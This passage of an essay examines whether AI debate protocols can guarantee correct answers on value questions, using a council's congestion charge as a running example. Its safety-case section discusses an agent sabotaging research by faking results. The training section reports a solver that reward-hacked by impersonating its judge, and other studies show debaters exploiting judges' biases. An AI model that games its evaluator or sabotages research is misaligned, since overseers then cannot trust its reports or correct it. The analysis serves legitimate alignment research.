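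A very small debate shows why. Alice, who argues that the charge is fair, opens with one of two points: better buses or cleaner air. Bob replies with one of two others: low wages or lost trade for shops. The judge then gives a verdict, which depends on what each of them said:

| Alice's opening | Bob replies "low wages" | Bob replies "lost trade" |
|---|---|---|
| Better buses | Fair | Not fair |
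| Cleaner air | Fair | Fair |

Backward induction finds the outcome of optimal play by starting from the last move. If Alice opens with buses, Bob replies with lost trade and wins. She therefore opens with cleaner air, which wins whatever Bob says, and the outcome is "fair".

There are 16 ways to fill in the four verdicts, so this debate has 16 possible judges. Optimal play leads to "fair" with seven of them and to "not fair" with the other nine. Two of the 16 ignore the arguments and give the same verdict in all four cases.

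Longer debates work the same way. We can label every possible finished debate with the judge's verdict, then label each position one move earlier with the best result available to the debater whose turn it is, and continue back to the opening. If the number and length of the statements are limited, this always gives the question a single label. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) relies on a general fact of this kind, that all optimal strategies in a two-player zero-sum game lead to the same expected result, called the value of the game.

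The questions that end up with the label "yes" form a set:

L_H = {q : ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … ∃xₙ₋₁ H(q, x₀, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) = 1}.

L_H is the set of questions for which a debate judged by H returns yes under optimal play. So debate with H solves L_H, in the sense of Theorem 1, by definition, and the same would be true of any judge.

Debate solves L_H perfectly even when the judge ignores the debaters or always sides with whoever spoke last. If the judge reads only the question, L_H is the set of questions to which the judge's first reaction is yes. If the judge always sides with the last speaker, L_H is empty when Bob speaks last and contains every question when Alice does.

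Theorem 1 still has content, because the sets L_H include every problem in PSPACE as H ranges over all fast programs. If fairness were a problem in PSPACE, debate with some fast judge would decide it correctly. But the theorem gives no way to tell whether Carol or Dan is such a judge.

The council has some control over H. It could use panels that vote, give judges better instructions or practice, and give more weight to people who judge well, as Irving and colleagues suggest. But to know whether such a change is an improvement, the council needs some idea of the right answers that does not come from the judge. Irving and colleagues propose identifying good judges by comparing them with a stronger signal, such as a majority vote, or by independent tests. They cite research in which measures of cognitive ability and open-mindedness partly predicted belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument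 by whether one already accepts its conclusion. Tests like these could help, but a comparison with the majority is riskier, because in a city where most people shared Carol's view of cleaners it would count against Dan.

### Why the oracle theorem is not true by definition

This second argument works against a judge who listens to a whole debate and then votes, but not against the oracle protocol. The council's procedure M, with the judge's 400 answers filled in, has a result whether or not anyone holds a debate. The theorem shows that a game in which the judge answers at most one question has the same result. The two results have separate definitions, so their agreement needs a proof. The oracle protocol also has the advantage that the same protocol works for every judge, so nobody has to find a judge to fit the problem.

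The protocol can do this because it requires less of the human. Zhang and colleagues point out that the verifier in these analyses is an efficient algorithm that occasionally queries a human for a judgement. The rules determine who wins, and the human only answers a small question.

If the same person also acts as referee, the guarantee holds only when they follow the rules and decide the debate on the step Bob named, even if the other 9,999 entries in Alice's transcript impressed them. They may find this hard. Irving and colleagues describe a debater who makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point. The opponent shows that the weaker point was misleading, which should be enough to win, but the judge may still be tempted to believe the convincing one. If the judge votes on the overall impression, the debate becomes a different game, and the only remaining certainty is that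 debate solves L_H.

### Detecting a fact and setting a standard

At step 6,120, the judge says whether the night bus will run when the cleaners' shifts end. Here the judge is a detector, someone whose answer is evidence about a fact that does not depend on it. Suppose instead that the council asks a cleaner whether she would rather keep the £10 or have the bus. If she has thought about it and prefers the bus, she sets the standard, because her preference makes "the bus" the right answer.

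Getting from faithfulness to truth takes a different extra premise in each case. For a detector, let T be an imaginary oracle that gives the true answer to every question. The theorem guarantees the verdict Mᴼ(x). That verdict is true if two things hold:

- M reaches a true conclusion when it receives true answers, so that Mᵀ(x) is the true answer to x.
- The judge agrees with T on every question that M asks while working on x.

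If the second condition holds, the run with the judge and the run with T go through the same steps, so Mᴼ(x) = Mᵀ(x). If the first condition also holds, the verdict is true. Together the conditions are demanding, because the council's procedure asks 250 factual questions and one wrong answer can reverse the result.

Zhang and colleagues state this kind of premise explicitly in their model. They study a person who questions a single AI system, for instance about whether a conference schedule contains a clash. The model covers only claims that are true or false before the questioning starts. The person may misread a timetable, so whoever applies the model has to supply a limit on how often the person carries out a check wrongly. The guarantee about truth requires both that limit and a limit on how often a check lets a false claim through.

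If the judge sets the standard, there is no independent fact for the judge to get wrong. The argument then needs a premise about authority, that the right answer to x is whatever this judge would conclude by this procedure. Faithfulness to Mᴼ(x) is then the same as truth, but only because the premise has already chosen the judge and the procedure. Few people would dispute a cleaner's authority over her own preferences, but Carol and Dan both claim to be right about whether the charge is acceptable for cleaners. If fairness is an independent fact, at least one of them is wrong, and the theorem guarantees that debate will reproduce that judge's mistake. If each of them sets their own standard, the charge is fair by Carol's and unfair by Dan's, and the council still has to decide whose standard counts. Philosophers disagree about whether moral truths are independent of anyone's judgement, and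 the theorems are compatible with either position.

The same person can both set the standard for a correct answer and judge which answer meets it, even on a matter of taste. Kovařík and Carey define truth separately from the judge's verdict, using a function τ that measures how far an answer is from the truth. For the question of which restaurant to visit, they suggest that τ could measure how dissatisfied the diner would be at each one. The diner's experience is then the standard, but the diner's choice at the end of a debate is only a prediction of that experience and can be wrong.

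Writers on debate often use "correct" without saying whether human judgement defines correctness or can itself be wrong. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* represents human judgement by an oracle and uses "x is in L" to mean that the correct answer is yes. *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, describes the goal of the theory as protocols that "guarantee the correctness of human judgements". The 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate uses both senses. When it discusses drafting laws, human judgement defines correctness. Its closing section calls the oracle "likely to be flawed" and leaves open what to do when it gives incorrect answers, which it could not do if it defined correctness. The two passages are consistent if "human judgement" means what people would judge after long reflection in the first, and the answers of a rater with only an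 afternoon in the second.

### Four verdicts a debate could match

Even a single judge can have several verdicts on the same question, and a debate can be faithful to one but not the others.

| Verdict | In the congestion case | Whether the theorems reach it |
|---|---|---|
| First reaction | "Everyone pays the same, so it's fair" | Only if the arguments leave it unchanged |
| Verdict after this debate | The judge's vote after hearing Alice and Bob | Always under optimal play, but by definition |
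| Considered verdict | The result of all 10,000 steps with the judge's 400 answers | Yes, through the oracle theorem, for a given M |
| Verdict of an idealised judge | The same procedure, with answers from someone fully informed and free of bias | Only if the actual judge's answers lead M to the same result |

The verdict after a debate can be far from the considered verdict even when the judge reasons well. Kovařík and Carey study debates in which each statement reveals one fact and the judge updates by the laws of probability. Suppose a tax is fair only if it meets ten conditions, and it meets all of them. The judge begins by giving each condition an even chance, independently of the others. Each debater may make three statements, and neither can lie. The debater who argues that the tax is fair reveals that three conditions hold, and the opponent reveals irrelevant facts. Seven conditions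 are still open, so the judge puts the probability that the tax is fair at (1/2)⁷, or about 0.8%.

Both debaters have played optimally, yet the verdict is almost as wrong as possible. The judge overlooks only that the opponent chose to avoid the subject. If each debater could make ten statements, the first debater could reveal all ten conditions, and the judge would conclude that the tax is fair. Kovařík and Carey prove in general that such a debate reaches the truth if each side can reveal every fact the answer depends on, but can fail badly if each side can make even one statement fewer than that requires.

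The oracle protocol avoids this failure because Alice may claim at the start that all ten conditions hold, and Bob must then name one that doesn't. Kovařík and Carey leave such claims out of their basic model but regard them as critical to whether debate works. The same judge can thus reach opposite conclusions about the same tax under different rules. Speaking order can matter too. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* reports a significant bias in favour of whoever spoke second. A verdict that changes with the speaking order is a poor guide to what the judge values. The considered verdict doesn't have this problem, since M with the judge's answers gives the same result whoever speaks first.

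Many people who think that human judgement sets the standard mean what Carol would think after the ideal reflection that Irving and Askell describe, not what she thinks now. This rules out her disregard for cleaners, but it also makes the actual Carol a detector again, because her answer at step 6,180 is now evidence of what the idealised Carol would say, and it may be wrong. If the idealised Carol would answer no, a debate judged by the actual Carol still returns "fair". That result is faithful to the actual Carol's considered verdict under M but not to the idealised standard. To rule this out, we need a premise of the same form as the one about the night bus, that the actual judge agrees with the idealised judge on M's queries, or at least on enough of them to leave the result unchanged.

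### What faithfulness is worth

Defenders of debate can reply that factual questions also require an assumption about the judge. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), researchers recruited people with mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 to judge debates over factual claims about it. These judges were right 70.1% of the time, while language models judging with matching personas were right 78.5% of the time. Even though the claims had true answers, how often debate led to them depended on who was judging. If this dependence were enough to rule out debate on ethics, it would also rule out debate on medicine.

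This reply refutes the view that the theorems alone deliver truth about facts and fail only for values. But the two cases still differ in practice. A programmer can prove that a primality test is correct, and researchers can score a judge of COVID-19 claims against known answers. The premise about step 6,180 has the same form, but the council has no list of correct answers to test it against.

Defenders can also reply that matching a considered verdict with much less deliberation is a substantial result, even if the verdict is not always true. An election audit checks that the announced winner is the candidate the votes elected. It provides no evidence that the voters chose well, but people still have good reason to want one, because without it whoever counts the votes could decide the result. The oracle theorem offers similar protection against the debaters. An honest Bob can defeat a false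 transcript even if Alice has unlimited computing power, so a system whose own goals favored the charge could not trick Dan into accepting "fair". Without some such protection, a council that cannot spend 100 hours deliberating has to rely on its first reaction or on an adviser whose word it cannot check.

With Carol as judge, the same protection works against the cleaners. Bob cannot win at step 6,180, however well he understands their situation, because Carol has already heard about the wage and the bus and still answers yes. Debates that take little of her time would also let the council apply her judgement to many more decisions than she could consider herself. Before relying on these debates, the council would have to decide who answers the 150 evaluative questions, and in this example that choice alone determines whether the charge is fair.

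## The view that value questions should stay outside the guarantee

The council could avoid choosing between Carol and Dan by keeping value questions out of its debates. It would use debate to find out whether the night bus will run, and decide for itself whether the charge is acceptable. Some of the researchers who have done most to develop debate make a similar distinction. The clearest example is UK AISI's safety case sketch, which builds on the debate theorems and excludes value judgements.

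### How the safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In this safety case, an AI company uses a language-model agent to do AI research inside a sealed data centre, and the agent sends back something like a research paper. A second copy of the system advises the developers but cannot run code. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by faking results. To prevent this, developers use debate to train the agent to be honest, and continue the training while it is in use.

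The company may ask only "conceptual and empirical questions related to AI R&D", and UK AISI excludes questions that involve "(some notion of) value judgements". It defines honesty as giving correct answers, so an agent that sincerely reports a mistaken belief does not count as honest. The argument then rests on four key claims:

1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game well.
2. A system that plays the game well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
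3. The error rate stays low during use, because training continues.
4. With so few errors, the system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

Claim 2 relies on debate theory. Developers cannot check most answers directly, so they compare debate with a deliberation procedure, M, that they believe would find the truth. Here M consists of laying out every possible argument and counterargument and having human judges, or a model that imitates them, decide each line of argument. Claim 2 requires that debate give nearly the same answers as M and that M's answers be true for most tasks.

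The debate theorems support only the first part, faithfulness to the judge. To support the second, UK AISI needs three more premises: that arguments of this form lead to the truth, that small changes in the inputs would not change M's result, and that the judges' answers are accurate enough (the assumption of good human input).

### Which claim would fail

Judges' random mistakes should cancel out over many rounds of training, so the assumption concerns systematic errors, which judges make predictably and in the same direction. UK AISI divides the assumption into two requirements. Human judgement must have "bounded systematic error with respect to reality", and the model that imitates the judges must not differ too much from them.

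Developers could still test how well the model imitates Carol on value questions by asking her the same questions and comparing the answers. The requirement about reality suits questions on which the judge detects a fact, such as whether the night bus will run, but it fails for value questions, such as whether the charge is acceptable. If Carol sets the standard for what is acceptable, the requirement has no clear meaning, and if she doesn't, developers have no agreed way to test it.

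UK AISI suggests using trial debates as evidence that human input is good. In mathematics, developers could compare people's verdicts with known answers. In other subjects, they could check whether the verdicts look roughly reasonable and avoid known biases. The researchers concede that accuracy in mathematics may not carry over to other subjects, that people may have biases nobody has noticed, and that it is hard to say how much systematic error is acceptable. For value questions, only the rough check is available, and Carol would pass it if the checkers shared her view of cleaners.

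Claim 2 would therefore fail, and claims 3 and 4 depend on it. Continued training can only keep the error rate from rising above the level claim 2 established, and claim 4 uses that rate in a calculation. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions, gets 0.1% of them wrong, and would need 100 bad actions to sabotage a project. The expected number of errors is 10, well below 100. Now suppose that 500 of those actions depend on value questions and the judges are systematically wrong about 40% of them. That adds 200 errors, which is more than sabotage requires. In practice the developers could not do this second calculation, because they would have no way to estimate the 40%. Claim 1 would survive, since a system can learn to win debates in front of Carol as well as in front of Dan.

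UK AISI argues only briefly for excluding value questions. One reason its researchers give is that they expect people to have less systematic bias on the remaining questions, which helps explain why a few errors could do little harm. They later suggest that moral and emotional bias is probably less common in AI research, though they expect other cognitive biases and failures of reasoning to remain. Even with the exclusion, they expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to establish.

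Both reasons concern how reliable judges are and don't depend on whether moral facts exist, so the exclusion could be temporary. If researchers showed that people's systematic errors on some class of moral questions were small, or found a protocol that worked around them, these reasons would no longer apply to that class.

UK AISI's research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory* raises a further problem with prover-estimator debate, the newer protocol that the safety case assumes. The protocol's theorems give no guarantee for problems that have no perfect answer, where "the debate could output anything". An arbitrary output would be worse than one faithful to a bad judge, because even Carol's considered verdict is predictable. The agenda proposes looking for a weaker guarantee of honesty without correctness, under which a debate would return the system's actual best guess. Nobody has yet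 settled how to define honesty in this sense.

### The doubts of 2018 and the experiment nobody has run

Irving and colleagues had a similar worry when they proposed debate. They built a website on which two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about it before a judge who cannot see it. Each debater may reveal a single pixel. In informal games, the researchers found lying extremely difficult. If Alice says a spot is the cat's green eye, Bob has to say something like "that's a blade of grass". Alice can then ask why there is no green just above or below it, and if Bob disputes a colour, she can reveal the pixel.

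A debate about fairness has no equivalent of that pixel. Irving and colleagues ask whether people can be talked out of "initially wrong moral sentiments" and leave the question to experiment. They also doubt whether the complexity results hold "if humans cannot formalize their criteria for judgment". The 2023 oracle protocol partly answers this doubt because it needs only the judge's answers, but someone still has to formalize the procedure that decides which questions to ask.

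"AI safety via debate" (2018) also offers a basis for excluding value questions. It proposes that judges reward a debater who admits ignorance and can defend the admission. If people judge some kinds of question worse than others, it suggests, knowing which ones they cannot judge with confidence may be enough. It treats honest ignorance as harmless and a successful lie as potentially disastrous. The safety case in effect admits ignorance about a whole class of questions in advance.

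Irving and colleagues proposed an experiment to find out whether such caution is necessary. Researchers would pick a subject on which people's unaided answers tend to be biased, and measure how the bias changes as debates go from one step to two or three. If the bias shrank with each step, that would be a reason to include some value questions in the guarantee.

Nobody appears to have run this experiment on moral questions, although several studies contain parts of it. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* used 145 moral dilemmas and other contested questions, but a language model was the judge. Across repeated debates on the same question, the judge picked the same side about 85% of the time. The researchers take this as evidence that its prior beliefs strongly influenced its decisions, though one side may usually have had the better case. They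 left it to later work to measure judges' biases and test whether debate reduces them.

An overlapping team then studied the question with human judges, but on matters of fact. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments. Judges chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the general topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, but did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer instead. People with mistaken beliefs can thus move towards the truth, although judges still chose the false statement more than 40% of the time after a debate. The researchers also tested whether a correction carried over to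 a related question about the same topic. Accuracy on that question rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Every debate had three turns per side, so the study does not show the effect of additional turns.

Debate can also increase the effect of a judge's biases, because debaters can exploit them. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) used language models to write 68 debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, one side used a style meant to exploit a bias, such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. Among 369 participants, these styles shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The researchers had kept only manipulations that swayed at least one AI judge and pushed none the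 other way, so ordinary debates might show a smaller effect. But training rewards debaters for winning, so trained debaters would also tend to use manipulations that work.

For moral questions, the experiment would need a measure of bias that does not rely on an answer key. The researchers could describe the same charge to Carol twice, once as falling on cleaners and once as falling on junior clerks with the same pay and hours. If she accepts it only for the cleaners, and the gap narrows as the debates get longer, debate has reduced that bias. This test would work only for differences that everyone agrees should not matter. If Carol insisted that cleaners and clerks deserve different treatment, the researchers would have to decide whether she was biased or held another view.

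### Evidence from training on mathematics

The best evidence that debate training still works when the judge is weak comes from mathematics. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied reward hacking, in which a system learns to exploit its judge's mistakes instead of doing the task well. They trained a language model to solve competition-style problems, with a weaker model as judge. In the baseline, the solver presented its solution without a critic. In the debate version, before the judge decided, a critic argued that the solution was wrong.

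In the baseline, the solver learned to fool the judge. By 60% of the way through training, almost all its solutions contained passages in which it impersonated the judge or the critic, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held up. Peak accuracy was also modestly higher, at 74.7% of problems solved compared with 72.6% in the baseline. A model trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%.

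Kenton and colleagues also ran a test close to the 2018 proposal's comparison of debate lengths. With a deliberately weakened judge, a solution followed by a critique worked better than a solution alone, and adding a rebuttal worked better still. With the standard judge, the rebuttal made no difference. The debates with the weakened judge were of poor quality, however, with the critic inventing quotations and the solver replying in capital letters.

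The researchers note that tasks involving value judgements "may behave differently", because without an objective standard an AI judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from arguments that only sound plausible. They say the most critical open question is whether the benefits of debate extend to domains without verifiable answers. They also list "subjective value judgments and tradeoffs" among the tasks that most need a method like debate, since nobody has correct answers to train on.

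Their measurements suggest another reason for caution. They did not train the debaters on the correct answers, but they needed those answers to discover that the baseline had gone wrong. Without the answers, they would have seen only a rising reward, which looks the same whether a system is getting better at mathematics or at fooling the judge. The same problem affected the design of the debates. In early runs, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, so the researchers had to impose a word limit. A council that trained debaters on questions of fairness might notice that one side always won, but without known correct answers it could not plot accuracy against reward to see whether a rule had fixed the problem.

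### Where the boundary runs

Keeping value questions outside the guarantee is hard, even in AI research. In the safety case, the second copy of the system helps developers choose which research to pursue. Suppose one project would probably make chatbots slightly less likely to give dangerous medical advice, and another has a small chance of preventing a much larger disaster. Evidence can inform these estimates, but the choice between the projects also depends on how much a small chance of preventing a disaster is worth.

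Ordinary words can also require value judgements. One of UK AISI's example tasks is to determine what rule is "appropriate" for storing context in a program that operates a computer. A rule that saves money may make the program lose information more often, so what is appropriate depends on how its owners weigh cost against reliability. To check a finished paper, developers would hold debates on questions such as whether it is "informative relative to the original question". Two competent reviewers could agree on everything in the paper and still disagree about whether it is informative.

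These cases are milder than the dispute about cleaners, and developers could reasonably tolerate some disagreement about storage rules. But the phrase "some notion of" in the exclusion leaves open which cases it covers, and the choice of notion affects safety. UK AISI warns that on under-specified tasks, such as giving research advice, a system could choose harmful answers from among many plausible ones. Each recommendation would survive a debate on its own, even though together they would serve the system's own ends.

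### Conditional questions

A natural reply is to admit only conditional questions, meaning questions about what follows from values stated in advance. Another of the safety case's example tasks already has this form, since the agent is told to improve a training technique and is given the measure to optimise. The council could likewise set weights for the things it cares about and ask which policy scores higher given those weights.

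Suppose it compares the flat £10 charge with a version that exempts night workers. It scores each from 0 to 10 on two criteria, then takes a weighted average:

| | Flat charge | Charge with exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in traffic | 8 | 6 |
| Protection of low-paid workers | 3 | 7 |
| Total if traffic counts for 50% | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| Total if traffic counts for 80% | 7.0 | 6.2 |

Once the council has fixed the weights and a rule for turning evidence into scores, the question has the form the theorems require. If Alice claims the wrong winner, her calculation must contain a false score or an arithmetic mistake, and Bob can point to it. The judge checks facts, and the council can test the judge on similar forecasts from other cities where the results are known. The good-human-input assumption then means what it does in AI research.

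The council can also ask about all possible weights at once. If w is the weight on traffic, the flat charge scores 8w + 3(1 − w) and the version with the exemption scores 6w + 7(1 − w). The flat charge wins only if w is greater than 2/3. Carol and Dan can both accept this and see exactly where they disagree. If one policy had won for every weight that any council member would defend, the council could have adopted it without settling the disagreement.

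But conditional questions don't settle what the weights should be. Carol gives the interests of cleaners no weight, so she would set w at 1, and the correct result of a debate would then be that the flat charge wins by 8 to 6. The council also had to decide what to score. If it had left out the protection of low-paid workers, the table would not have included the issue Carol and Dan disagree about.

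The scores can contain value judgements too. The council could measure the reduction in traffic by counting cars, but someone had to decide that a charge equal to 10% of a cleaner's pay for a shift should score 3. Replacing the score with the percentage would make it factual, but would imply that losing 10% of a cleaner's pay is no worse than losing 10% of a banker's.

Even using a weighted average is a moral choice, because an average allows a large enough reduction in traffic to make up for any burden on cleaners. The council's original procedure did not allow this, since it treated the charge as unfair if it was unacceptable for even one group. Debate can work out what each rule implies, but the council has to choose a rule before the conditional question can be asked.

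## Whether the judge gives a stable answer to each question

All three views assume that the judge has an answer. At step 6,180 of the council's procedure, Dan says that a charge of 10% of a shift's pay is unacceptable for cleaners who work at night, and he would say the same tomorrow. Real judges are less steady than this. If the council asked a hundred residents the same question, 52 might say yes and 48 no, and a resident who said yes before a debate might say no after it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed their second protocol to handle disagreement between people, but their theory accounts much less well for a judge whose answer changes because of the debate.

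### Debating with probabilities

In the simple protocol, Alice writes down a yes or no for every step, and Bob names one that is wrong. If people disagree about step 6,180, neither entry is wrong in that sense, so the second protocol asks Alice for a probability instead. She still claims that the procedure M returns yes. She and Bob go through M one step at a time, and at each step:

1. Alice states a probability, p̂, that the answer at this step is yes, given the earlier entries it depends on. For arithmetic, p̂ is simply 0 or 1.
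2. Alice asks a separate copy of Bob for a random number between 0 and 1, and Bob asks a separate copy of Alice for another. They add the two and drop any whole number, so 0.62 and 0.71 give 0.33.
3. If the result is at most p̂, the entry for this step is yes. Otherwise it is no.
4. Bob may stop the game if he thinks p̂ is wrong.

If Bob stops the game, the judge collects r human answers to the question at that step and calculates the share that are yes. Bob wins if this share differs from p̂ by at least 1/(4d), where d is fixed in advance and sets how accurate Alice has to be. Otherwise Alice wins. If Bob never stops the game, the entry at the last step is the verdict.

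The joint draw prevents either side from choosing the random outcomes. In 2018, Irving and colleagues described, but did not solve, the problem that a dishonest debater could pick outcomes that are each plausible but almost never occur together. Suppose 95% of residents would say yes to each of the council's 150 evaluative questions. If Alice could choose the entries, she could write 150 yeses, and Bob could not call any one of them unlikely. But if a different resident answered each question, the chance of 150 yeses would be 0.95¹⁵⁰, about 1 in 2,200. With the joint draw, one honest side is enough to make the result random, because adding any number to a uniformly random one and keeping only the fractional part gives another uniformly random number.

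### A split of 52 to 48

M can return yes on one run and no on the next for the same question, so the theory needs a rule for what counts as M's answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the standard rule, under which M decides a question if it returns yes with probability above 2/3 when the answer is yes and below 1/3 when the answer is no. For procedures that meet this condition and one more, described below, they prove that an honest Alice wins at least 60% of the time when the answer is yes. When the answer is no, Alice wins at most 40% of the time against an honest Bob. Taking the majority result of about 130 independent repeats of the whole debate raises the honest side's chance of winning to about 99%.

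Suppose M consists of one question, whether the charge is acceptable for night cleaners, and 52% of residents say yes. M returns yes with probability 0.52, which lies between the two thresholds, so the theorem doesn't apply. If both debaters follow the rules, the verdict will be yes in about 52% of debates, so a second debate could easily reverse the first.

The council could change M to poll many residents and take the majority answer. With 101 residents, the chance of a majority for yes is about 66%, just short of the threshold. With 1,001 it is about 90%, and the theorem applies again. But this changes the question to whether more than half of residents accept the charge. The answer is a fact about the residents, and it doesn't show that the other 48% are mistaken. Polling the same number of people in a suburb where only 48% accept the charge would give an equally reliable no.

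A narrow majority may still be a good reason to act. Councils settle many matters by vote without expecting the vote to show that the losing side was wrong. A council that wanted more than a narrow majority could treat any result between 1/3 and 2/3 as "people disagree" and take the decision back, as Irving and Askell suggest for questions on which people still disagree after reflection.

### Small changes that add up

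The other condition limits how strongly M reacts to small changes in people's answers. A procedure is *K-Lipschitz* if moving the probability of yes by a small amount on every question moves the probability of the final result by at most K times that amount. In symbols, for the actual source of answers O, every other source O′ and every input x,

|P[Mᴼ(x) = 1] − P[Mᴼ′(x) = 1]| ≤ K · max_z |P[O(z) = 1] − P[O′(z) = 1]|,

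where z ranges over the questions that M could ask. The condition matters because Alice's probabilities are only estimates. If each is off by a hair and M has a million steps, the errors together could reverse the verdict, although no single one is large enough for Bob to challenge.

A procedure that asks one question and returns the answer has K = 1. The council's rule is far more sensitive, because the charge counts as fair only if every group passes. If we ignore the factual questions for simplicity, and everyone would say yes to all 150 evaluative ones, M returns "fair" every time. If the share saying yes falls to 99% on each question, the chance of "fair" drops to 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 22%. For smaller changes, the drop in the chance of "fair" approaches 150 times the drop in the share saying yes, so K is about 150.

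A rule based on an average would be steadier. If M picked one of the 150 questions at random and returned a resident's answer to it, K would be 1. But M would seldom pick any one group's questions, so the protection that the strict rule provides would be lost. Giving up that protection is a moral choice, and a council would be making it for a technical reason if it switched rules to satisfy the theorem.

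### Twenty million answers

The proof sets d = 150K (rounded up) and r = 192 d² log 100. The logarithm is a natural one, since the proof's bounds are powers of e. For K = 1, d is 150 and

r = 192 × 150² × 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million.

The judge would need almost 20 million human answers to a single question. At 15 minutes each, as in the council example, that is about five million hours, compared with 100 hours to run the council's full procedure once. The debate would save human effort only if M involved more than 20 million questions. For the council's own rule, with K at 150, r is about 450 billion. Repetition also increases the number of answers needed. When residents are evenly divided, a shift of one percentage point in their opinion moves the chance of a yes majority among 1,001 of them from 50% to about 74%. K for that procedure is about 25, so r is almost 13 billion.

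These constants come from a proof, and nobody tuned them for use. The 192 is 3 × 8², where the 3 belongs to a standard bound on sampling error and the 8 to the accuracy the proof needs, 1/(8d). The log 100 keeps the chance of a misleading sample to 2%. The factor of 150 leaves room for all the errors together, which for a question whose answer is no add up to exactly the promised limit:

1/3 + 1/150 + 1/25 + 1/50 = 2/5.

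Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked the theorem with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. The Lean version uses different constants, and they advise readers who are unsure to trust the Lean constants.

By ordinary survey arithmetic, about 2 million answers would give the same accuracy, so a sharper bound would cut r by a factor of ten. But r is large mainly because Alice's figure has to be so accurate. With d at 150, Bob wins if it is off by 1/600, or a sixth of a percentage point. The theorem requires this accuracy because it covers questions on which M returns the right answer only slightly more than two-thirds of the time. If M returned it at least 90% of the time, the same proof would work with d = 6. Alice could then be off by about four points, and r would fall to about 32,000. That is still a lot of people, but the guarantee requires far more when opinion is divided, as it often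 is on ethical questions.

### Answers that depend on one another

The theorem also assumes that each answer is an independent draw from a distribution that stays fixed for that question. The council can come close to this by choosing a new resident at random each time. The assumption would fail if the residents discussed the charge with each other, or if a story about a stranded night worker appeared halfway through the survey.

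When M asks several questions, independent answers can lead it to a verdict that no resident would give. Suppose half the residents think the charge is acceptable for cleaners but not for shopkeepers, and the other half think the opposite. If a new randomly chosen resident answers each question, both answers are yes a quarter of the time, and M can then call the charge fair. Having one person answer both questions would prevent this, but the answers would no longer be independent.

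### Judges whom the debate changes

The 2018 model allows a judge who changes during a debate, because its judge can be any fixed, fast function of the whole transcript. A judge who loses patience after the fifth statement still fits the model, but the debate then solves whatever problem that judge defines.

The oracle model is stricter and requires each question to have one distribution of answers, whatever came before it. Suppose 52% of residents say yes at step 6,180 when they see only the question, the 10% and the bus, but 60% say yes after hearing Alice argue for an hour. An honest Alice who states 52% would lose if the council surveyed the people who had heard her. The protocol avoids this by showing raters only the entries that the step depends on. A council that wants the guarantee therefore has to use people who have not followed the debate, which is hard to reconcile with the hope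 that debate will help judges think. If an argument ought to change people's minds, M has to include it in the question.

For judges who do hear the whole debate, Irving and colleagues proposed a test of convergence, which is that further argument should no longer persuade the judge by the last statement. If each new statement still makes the judge change sides at the end, they write, "the model is not working". Researchers can check this by asking judges for their opinion after different statements. If 40% of judges change sides after the second statement and 2% after the sixth, the debate has probably converged. If 40% still change sides after the sixth, the verdict depends on when the debate stopped.

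Even if judges converge within one debate, their answer may not be stable, because they could settle on yes when Alice speaks first and on no when Bob does. Irving and colleagues expected that speaking order might matter, and in their experiment with handwritten digits it did. With six pixels and a liar who had to commit to a false digit in advance, the honest debater won 87.4% of games when it moved first and 90.4% when it moved second. When the liar did not have to commit, the figures were 67.4% and 81.5%. The judge was a fixed program that never saw the order of the moves, so an advantage for the second speaker can come from the game itself, in which the second player knows more when it moves, and doesn't prove that a judge is unstable. To offset the effect of order, Irving and colleagues suggested having both debaters speak at once, holding two debates with the order reversed, or giving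 one side a handicap, as in Go.

### Debates on subjective questions

The most direct evidence on moral questions comes from the experiment in which AI debaters tended to side with the judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, began with 300 questions: 250 moral scenarios and 50 contested matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They put each question to four language models (GPT-o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) five times, then reworded it and asked again. They dropped every question on which rewording changed any model's position, which left 145. Rewording therefore changed at least one model's position on more than half of the questions, and the debates covered only the questions on which positions were steadiest.

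Before a debate, one model read a description of a judge likely to disagree with it, then chose a side. For example, a model that had put doing one's duty above retribution read that the judge was vindictive and inclined to vigilante justice. All four models changed sides much more often with such a description than without one (p < 0.0001). The GPT models changed sides more often when they faced an opponent, while Claude and Gemini did so more often when they advised the judge without an opponent.

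The description was fictional. The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had no persona and was instructed to be objective. The experiment therefore shows that debaters adapt to the judge they expect, but not how a judge with those views would have voted. This adaptation still matters for stability, because a judge who hears a whole debate may hear a different case depending on who the debaters think is listening. A council could limit the adaptation by choosing its raters at random after Alice has stated her figure.

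To measure the effect of speaking order, Carro and colleagues had each pair of models hold 290 debates, speaking in turn. If the order had no effect, the second speaker would win about 145 of them, and between 128 and 162 in 95% of such experiments. The second speaker won far more than that in five of the six pairings, all except GPT-o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

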